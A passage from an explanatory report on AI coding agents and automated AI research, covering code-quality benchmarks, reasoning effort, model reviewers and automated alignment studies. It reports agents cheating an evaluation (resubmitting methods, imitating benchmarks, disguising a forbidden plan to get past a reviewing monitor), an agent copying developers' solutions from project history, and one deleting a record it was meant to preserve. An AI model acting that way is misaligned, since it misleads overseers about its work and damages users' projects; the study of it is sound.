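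Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command options with seven pairs of nearly identical branches.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Average erosion was 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for people, and average verbosity was 0.44 for agents and 0.19 for people. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human repositories whose histories they could compare. Agents' erosion grew about five times as fast per step, but this comparison is less reliable than the difference in levels because a step for an agent was a set of new requirements, while a step for people was the interval between two randomly sampled changes to a repository.

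### How much a prompt can improve

In the main experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told agents only to solve the specification completely. They also gave three GPT models a prompt that warned against oversized functions, needless checks and other bad habits. In the abstract, they say that quality prompts reduced initial erosion and verbosity by up to a third, which is about right for verbosity but far too low for erosion. In the body, they give maximum reductions of 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The detailed results for this prompt, averaged over whole runs, show reductions of 34% to 58% for erosion and 28% to 36% for verbosity.

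With this prompt, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, and its verbosity fell to 0.21, close to the human average. The cost per checkpoint rose by only 11%. Much of the original slop seems to have come from asking only for a working program.

The cleaner code was correct less often. GPT 5.5's strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18. The rate fell by 1.5 points for GPT 5.4 and not at all for GPT 5.3 Codex, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain. With the prompt, code usually started cleaner but still got worse as requirements accumulated, and only GPT 5.4 ended with better code than it started with.

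### Does this kind of slop cause trouble later?

Untidy code matters mainly if it makes later changes harder. In SlopCodeBench, erosion barely correlated with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and correlated only weakly with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). Program length predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50). The developers explain on the project's page, *Slop Code Bench*, that they use "slop" loosely for surface patterns and don't mean it as a verdict on the code as a whole.

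In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences more directly. They removed functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue in either the rewritten code or the human original. Both versions passed the existing tests, so any difference in success came from something those tests did not detect.

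Agents usually did worse when they built on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). In 454 cases, an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, and in about 292 of those it was the human version.

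The comparison may slightly favour human code, because developers wrote the fix and its tests with the human version in mind. Still, agent code is probably somewhat harder to build on. Standard measures of complexity and length mostly failed to predict where it would cause trouble. Differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. A lab that trained its agents to lower their erosion scores might therefore get neater code that was no easier to extend.

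Poor code may also make agents use more computation. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) suggests that models need more context when they write tests for less healthy code. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, as the programs grew longer and more tangled. So if expensive projects have worse code, the bad code could be a cause of the spending rather than a result of it.

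### Large projects and newer models

Agents have completed some very large pieces of work despite writing low-quality code. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes having agents work, with little supervision, on two software projects that would take a person between three and 30 years. The agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on the projects. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features.

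Greenblatt attributes this to how easily the agents could check their work. An agent builds a set of tests and then spends a very long time improving the program against them. It still makes bad decisions, but many show up as failures it can repair later. Several agents can write tests separately, so one agent's misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project. The approach works less well when software needs a clever idea, or when its parts interact so closely that developers can't build it piece by piece.

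The code quality in these projects was low. Greenblatt has since developed methods that he thinks would have made it mostly acceptable, though some parts would still have been very bad. He had to remind the agents to clean up their code even though the original instructions told them to. He thinks their poor taste is a major limit on code quality, even when the task is well specified.

This is one researcher's account of projects he doesn't identify, so nobody else can assess the code. It is still good evidence that extra computation can produce valuable software despite the slop. A company that wants a cheaper replacement for an existing program may care mostly about how the replacement behaves, while a lab whose researchers expect to modify the code every week would have more reason to worry about how it is written.

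Newer models sometimes write cleaner code too. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT 5.5, and verbosity fell from 0.50 to 0.32. But erosion rose slightly across Anthropic's models, from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. The public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, lists no newer models from either company.

There are more recent results on Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark from July 2026 with 100 tasks based on real changes to open-source projects. It reports how often a model's solution works, and how often it is also "tasteful", meaning that it passes further checks for bloat, fit with the project's conventions and general quality:

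| Model | Solution works | Works and is tasteful | Tasteful share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |

The newest models' code seems to have improved in quality as well as correctness, though more than a third of their working solutions still fail a quality check. Opus 5.5's solutions work no more often than Opus 5's but are tasteful more often, which test scores alone would not have shown. Two older language models supply some of the quality verdicts, so these figures are less trustworthy than a maintainer's review would be.

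### What happens when only the computation changes

METR's study shows that tests miss many faults, and SlopCodeBench shows that code usually gets worse as agents extend it. Neither can show that extra computation makes code worse, because METR didn't vary how long the agents worked, and in SlopCodeBench the requirements grew along with the amount of work. A proper experiment would give the same model the same task with different amounts of computation, then measure code quality as well as success.

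Sonar's *How reasoning impacts LLM coding models* (2025) comes closest to testing this. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, ran GPT-5 on more than 4,400 Java tasks at four levels of reasoning effort. The cost of a benchmark run rose from $22 at the lowest level to $189 at the highest. Complexity relative to the amount of code stayed between 0.227 and 0.233 at the minimal, medium and high levels, but the number of issues per passing solution rose with reasoning effort. According to *Report ChatGPT 5 coding gains come at a higher cost*, a trade-press article about the study, security improved markedly but the amount of code per task grew substantially.

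More code at the same density means more total complexity, so developers would have more to read and maintain. This is evidence that reasoning can reduce quality. However, GPT-5 is an old model, Sonar has an interest in finding problems that its products detect, and some of the extra code may have been necessary for the higher success rate. Length may also be easy to control separately. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, GPT-5 has one setting for reasoning effort and another for answer length.

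Other models have reasoned much more without writing more code. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) varied only the wording of a prompt. Six open models reasoned 2.4 to 7.4 times as much when asked to develop several approaches and choose the best, but their success rates hardly changed. Only wording that widened the scope of the task consistently led to larger code changes.

Extra reasoning can make a program more likely to work first time. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application 90 times. With Claude Opus 4.7 at high effort, five of 18 runs produced an application that needed no corrections. At the next effort level, 16 of 18 did, and the cost rose by only 9% to 29%. But when Mehta added a one-paragraph instruction to make the application look polished, only one run in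 six was free of faults at either level, so the benefit may depend heavily on the prompt. Mehta scored whether features worked and how the application looked, but did not assess how easy the code would be to maintain.

Mehta also gave some agents a tool for testing the application in a browser. The tool raised costs by 42% to 68% on Opus 4.7 without making the application more reliable, because most faults occurred during installation or startup, where the tool couldn't detect them.

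*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found the same limitation in a larger experiment with eight recent models. At higher effort, agents generally checked their work more, whether they passed or failed the task. The extra work occasionally did direct harm. In one task, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve, while its lower-effort attempt passed.

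Such reversals could easily be due to chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new ones but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. But the researchers ran each task only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs per task, reversals occurred about as often as random variation would produce.

The researchers also found that on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the original developers' solution in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Researchers who measure code quality with the history in place could therefore attribute a good design to extra reasoning when the agent had copied it from a person.

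Even the effort setting is an imperfect measure of computation. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it made four times as many calls and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning turned off as at low effort. It appears to have compensated with more trial and error.

In several other experiments, more computation improved success, at least up to a point. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), raising a strict token limit increased the share of tasks that agents resolved from 63.0% to 82.4%. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) found that medium effort gave most of the benefit for repairing code, while high effort further improved the tests that agents wrote. Better tests could be a good use of extra computation, because they would also catch more faults in later attempts.

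*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests work closer to research. Agents modified code for training AI models and were scored on the result of the training. Average scores rose from 0.094 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.196 at the highest. Agents at low effort mostly adjusted settings, while agents at high effort changed what the model learned from or how it learned. The extra reasoning seems to have led them to try more ambitious changes. But a successful change could still make the code hard for the next researcher to understand.

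FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tests code for both correctness and quality. Code that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports each model at the effort level where it scored best. According to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, Opus 5.5 had the top score in October 2026, with 54.6 at medium effort. If Cognition also tested Opus 5.5 at higher effort levels, it scored no better, but the difference may have been tiny.

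Longer reasoning usually seems to make code more likely to work, with diminishing returns. The evidence that it makes code worse comes mainly from one study of GPT-5. There is even less evidence about the other ways of using computation, and none of these experiments varied the number of attempts or agents and then had maintainers judge the results. Repeated revision seems most likely to do harm, because each round can add code and removing it rarely improves test results. But the effect of the quality prompt in SlopCodeBench suggests that the outcome would depend a lot on whether the agent used those rounds to add features or to clean up.

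### Can model reviewers catch what tests miss?

A lab could use some of the extra computation to have a model review the code. Peng and colleagues found that model judges can apply detailed rubrics to coding work fairly well. Deciding whether a project should accept a change is harder. *MathlibPR* (2026) tested this on proposed additions to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. All the additions already compiled, which in this library means the computer had accepted their proofs. Models had to predict whether maintainers considered an addition ready to include. None did so reliably, even with more background information or access to the whole library.

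These additions were known to be correct, so the reviewer had to judge things like whether a definition was general enough or in the right place. Maintainers sometimes disagree about these things too. In METR's study, they rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, so even an excellent model reviewer might agree with a particular maintainer only some of the time.

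Model reviewers can also be too critical. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether code met a written requirement, without letting them run it. The models systematically reported faults in correct code. This contrasts with the lenient judges in the study by Jain and colleagues, and suggests that a reviewer's errors depend on the model and the prompt's instructions.

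Reviewers are more reliable when they have a good solution for comparison. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge on merge conflicts, which arise when two developers change the same code in incompatible ways, and showed it the developer's own resolution. On 292 cases with human labels, the judge accepted none of the bad resolutions and recognised 64.6% of the good ones. However, when the study used the judge on models' resolutions, the judge accepted four of the five that an ordinary program found to be structurally broken, so the simple automatic check was still worth running.

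The quality judges in *Senior SWE-Bench* also compare each patch with an expert's solution. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes an even more laborious approach, in which maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. Cognition reports 81% fewer false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro. These methods are good for comparing models, but a team that needs new code doesn't have an expert's solution to compare it with. Such a team might be able to write criteria once for a whole project, such as "use the existing function for detecting the language", and have a model apply them to every change.

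An agent could then use the reviewer's comments to revise its work, which the agents in METR's study had no chance to do. A comment that points to a duplicated function gives the agent something definite to fix. But if the reviewer reports problems that don't exist, the agent may add a check or special case for each one. The extra rounds of revision would then make the code longer but no better, and the tests would still pass.

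## What automated research has produced so far

A research agent has something like a coding agent's tests only when somebody has defined a numerical score for the question, and automated research has gone much better in those cases. Anthropic reports that in its project on supervising stronger models, described earlier, agents raised the "performance gap recovered" to 0.97 in 800 hours of work, for about $18,000. Results are harder to interpret when the output is an idea or a paper.

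### Ten faults with a score attached

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce each fault in a small open model.

Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked on the same fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model. The agents then shared their results and chose what to try next.

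For each benchmark, the score was

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark.

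An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gives the best result for each fault:

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
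| Jailbreaks | Agrees to a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | 39% |
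| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy scores on benchmarks the agents were optimising. But the top method for every fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a model judge scores the worst of it. Model judges scored some of the benchmarks too, so the research still relied on them, though each judge had a specific behaviour to look for.

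The agents' methods probably made the model worse at following instructions. The methods had to pass a check that the model had not become less capable, but the check caught only large drops. According to Chen and colleagues, scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but if the methods had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

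### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

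The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas because they never saw any results, and there were about four human ideas per fault, compared with roughly 150 scored methods from the agents. Even if the quality of both sets of ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure and agents search for promising methods.

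Another of their experiments is more relevant to judgement. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When a score is easy to obtain and informative, a good first idea seems to matter little, because the agent can abandon a bad one within the hour.

The agents' ideas were not very varied. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from earlier work. When two more agents had to produce methods that a model judge accepted as novel, the winning methods received higher novelty ratings than the human ideas. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

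People still supplied a lot of the judgement. They chose the faults to measure, and an agent can't improve a score for a fault that nobody has thought to measure. They also chose the benchmarks, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each one.

### How the agents tried to cheat

A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the fault it addressed, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

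The true number could be higher. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, made the final decision on each suspected case and might overlook the same things as the agents it was checking. Chen and colleagues also say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The team then had a slightly weaker model try to align a stronger one, which is closer to the problem a lab actually faces. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In its best attempt, the trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent needed only about 2,400 examples, but it had used this kind of audit to guide its search, and the released model's training had to address far more than ten faults.

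### Which tasks OpenAI's agents finish

Benchmarks are tidier than a lab's daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that its own researchers hand them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures for work done without human help:

| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
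| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Suppose agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If routine tasks rose from 10% to 65% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 24% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

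Ease of measurement doesn't fully explain which types of task agents succeed at. Agents usually fail at writing code to serve a model, even though it is easy to test whether the code works and how fast it runs. They may do better at monitoring training runs partly because most runs have no faults to find. If so, a high success rate could hide missed faults, much as raw agreement can make a lenient judge look better than it is.

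OpenAI's researchers value the agents anyway. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. In interviews, researchers still complained about "AI slop" and weak research judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

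Anthropic measures the share of its AI research in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction. This rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure partly depends on a model judge. In an outside assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this acceleration may not carry over to research with less clear goals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

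### Whole papers and proofs

People often judge agents that write whole papers by whether reviewers accept the work. In 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind *The AI Scientist*, submitted three papers by a newer version of its system to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. One scored an average of 6.33 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana AI's own reviewers concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

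Later that year, the Agents4Science conference had models both write the papers and do the first round of reviewing. It received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. The acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many papers were right, because it depends on how strict the model reviewers were and how many places the organisers had.

Human reviewers also miss errors that are easy to check. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported about 100 invented citations in about 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the previous year, out of more than 4,800. People had submitted these papers, presumably with a model's help. The rate is low, but false citations are among the simplest faults to find, and GPTZero didn't look for faulty experiments or arguments.

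Publishers have mostly responded by trying to reduce the number of papers they have to check. Since October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, has accepted survey articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review elsewhere. The site can also ban people who submit sufficiently bad AI output. These rules give authors a reason to check their work, but they also burden careful authors. They don't help anyone distinguish a plausible but wrong paper from a sound one.

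OpenAI's mathematics shows that even very strong research can need correction after release. On 6 October 2026 the company released results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others that day and made further fixes later in the month. A computer check can catch this kind of error automatically, but it can't do the same for errors in an argument that a future model will be safe.

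Evaluations of ideas alone are less encouraging. In TASTE, models were weak at choosing between proposals, and Si and colleagues found that ratings of models' ideas fell more than ratings of experts' ideas once researchers had carried them out.

### A system that judges its own hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, builds judging into the research process. It is a group of agents, originally based on Gemini 2.0, that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. A round works roughly as follows:

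1. A scientist describes a goal, such as finding an existing drug that might work against a type of leukaemia, and any constraints. A supervisor agent divides up the work.
2. A generation agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion between experts.
3. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness and novelty, and may break it into assumptions to check one by one.
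4. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. For the leading ones it simulates a debate of several turns before choosing a winner, while weaker ones get a quicker comparison.
5. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the best hypotheses. The results enter the tournament as new competitors, so they have to beat the originals.
6. A meta-review agent summarises the faults that keep appearing in the reviews and adds this feedback to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

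The ranking agent uses Elo ratings. These predict the result of a match from the difference in ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Every hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The ratings imply that a hypothesis has a 50% chance of beating one with an equal rating and a 76% chance of beating one rated 200 points lower. After each match the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more if the win was unexpected.

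Google found that the best hypotheses' ratings kept rising as the system used more computation. By itself, this shows only that the system rated its later hypotheses above its earlier ones. The top rating can also rise simply because more hypotheses have entered the tournament. The debates don't provide independent judgement, because the same family of models writes the hypotheses, argues for them and picks the winner.

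Google therefore checked the ratings against known answers to difficult science questions from GPQA. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings track correctness, at least on questions with a fixed answer. Experts also tended to prefer the co-scientist's output to that of other models, but that test covered only 11 research goals, and the experts were rating ideas that nobody had yet carried out.

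Laboratory results are stronger evidence. Scientists tested some of the suggested drugs on leukaemia cells, and several slowed the cells' growth at realistic doses. One of them, KIRA6, had no earlier evidence of use against this leukaemia. In a Stanford study of liver scarring, the system suggested three drug targets and the lead scientist picked two. Drugs aimed at two of the system's targets worked in lab-grown liver tissue, while those aimed at the scientist's targets did not. With only five targets, the difference could easily be luck, and drugs that work in cells often fail in patients.

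In another test, microbiologists at Imperial College London asked the system how a kind of genetic element spreads between species of bacteria. They had found the answer in experiments but had not yet published it. After two days, the system's top-ranked answer was the correct one, that the elements take tails from different viruses. Earlier work by the same team contained many of the facts it needed, but connecting them was still impressive.

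These results show that the co-scientist can propose ideas worth testing, but not how much the tournament contributed, because the scientists tested promising hypotheses that experts had also reviewed. To measure the tournament's contribution, a laboratory would have to test some low-rated hypotheses as well, without telling the experimenters how each was rated.

### Greenblatt and Patel on new ideas

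Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI research depends less than mathematics or physics on deep new ideas, and more on steady improvement that a lab can measure. However, he says models still need better taste and intuition about experiments. He debated these views with Dwarkesh Patel in *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 episode of Patel's podcast. Greenblatt's median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research is 2031, and he expects this could then produce four or five years of progress in a single year.

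His argument starts with small training tasks. A lab can give a model eight chips and ask it to train a tiny language model as quickly as possible, or to build a better image classifier. A program can score the result, so the lab can use thousands of such tasks for reinforcement learning. Progress is also visible along the way. A researcher trying to halve the time needed to reach a given training loss can see when the work is half done, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is close. And many improvements in machine learning add up, so a model can find them one at a time.

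Greenblatt expects skill on small tasks to transfer well, though not perfectly, to large ones. His best evidence is that models have improved since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to score, such as essay writing. He thinks models can already match a mediocre machine-learning researcher, but says mediocre researchers aren't very useful.

Patel accepts that models can become excellent at anything a program can score, but he doubts their ability to find new ways of framing a problem. He says models had found counterexamples and proved specific results in mathematics but hadn't invented anything like group theory. His example from AI is scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and computation. Somebody first had to think of studying that relationship and work out which experiments would reveal it. The benefit came much later, in better decisions about large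 training runs, so rewarding a model for this kind of idea would be expensive.

Greenblatt replies that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that models already produce much smaller ideas of the same sort. He also thinks machine learning is a shallow field in which even important ideas, including scaling laws, are easy to explain. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because an idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find.

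Greenblatt and Patel also disagree about why labs took so long to train models to reason. Greenblatt suspects that researchers could have had interesting results with GPT-3, and that they mostly lacked good settings, bug-free code and an intuition for the details. Patel points out that many capable people were working on the problem in 2022, but researchers solved it only when they had far more computation. Greenblatt answers that extra computation makes up for small mistakes, so better researchers could have managed with less. A shortage of skill and a shortage of computation explain the delay about equally well.

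Greenblatt and Patel come closest to agreeing about very large experiments. Greenblatt says the least verifiable part of AI research is making decisions about training runs so expensive that a lab gets only a few tries. He suggests studying the same questions at smaller scale, and training models to find bugs deliberately planted in training code. Patel thinks diagnosing a failing run still depends on the taste of very few people.

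The evidence so far favours Greenblatt on research where the goal is fixed. Chen and colleagues' agents did well without human ideas, and models in TasteVal used their experiments more efficiently than experts. Patel doubts models' ability to choose the goal, which people did in both studies. The Codex contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is a sign that this may be changing, but the evidence for it comes from interviews, and "helped generate" could mean a large or small role.

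If Greenblatt is right, alignment research might still fall behind. Chen and colleagues worry that serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make them slow to measure, while feedback on capabilities remains quick. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research on hard-to-supervise questions could mislead a lab about safety. A model that was very good at lowering training loss would help little with either problem.

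### Could steady progress be hidden?

A test from August 2026 suggests that models' judgement can be improving even while the people who use them for research keep rejecting the results. A researcher gave 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing the six-pixel digit experiment from the original debate paper, and marked each attempt against 14 requirements. These covered both the training of the judge and the search procedure that the debaters use to choose pixels.

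GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but not the rest, and GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders. One of o1's three attempts was the first to include a real search procedure. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the liar help its opponent. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

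With a pass-or-fail verdict, the ability seems to arrive suddenly with GPT-5. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. If a model meets each requirement independently with the same probability, its chance of meeting all 14 is that probability to the power of 14:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
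| 60% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

A user who tried each new model once would see almost no progress between the first two rows.

The researcher also argues that in 2023 this task would have looked impossible to verify. The attempts were so poor that checking them would have shown almost no differences in quality to reward. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks that seem hard to verify today might therefore become checkable as models improve.

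That is plausible for reproductions, but the researcher could write the 14 requirements only because the experiment had a known correct form. Nobody has such a list for an open research question. Models may also have seen the paper in training, since it had been public since 2018. Partial credit can also mislead, because the program with the missing minus sign might meet 13 of the 14 requirements, but its results would be worthless as a test of debate.

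A finer measure doesn't always reveal hidden progress either. TASTE scores models on many pairs rather than giving a single pass or fail, and newer models still did not do clearly better. However, the test was so small that it could have missed slow progress.
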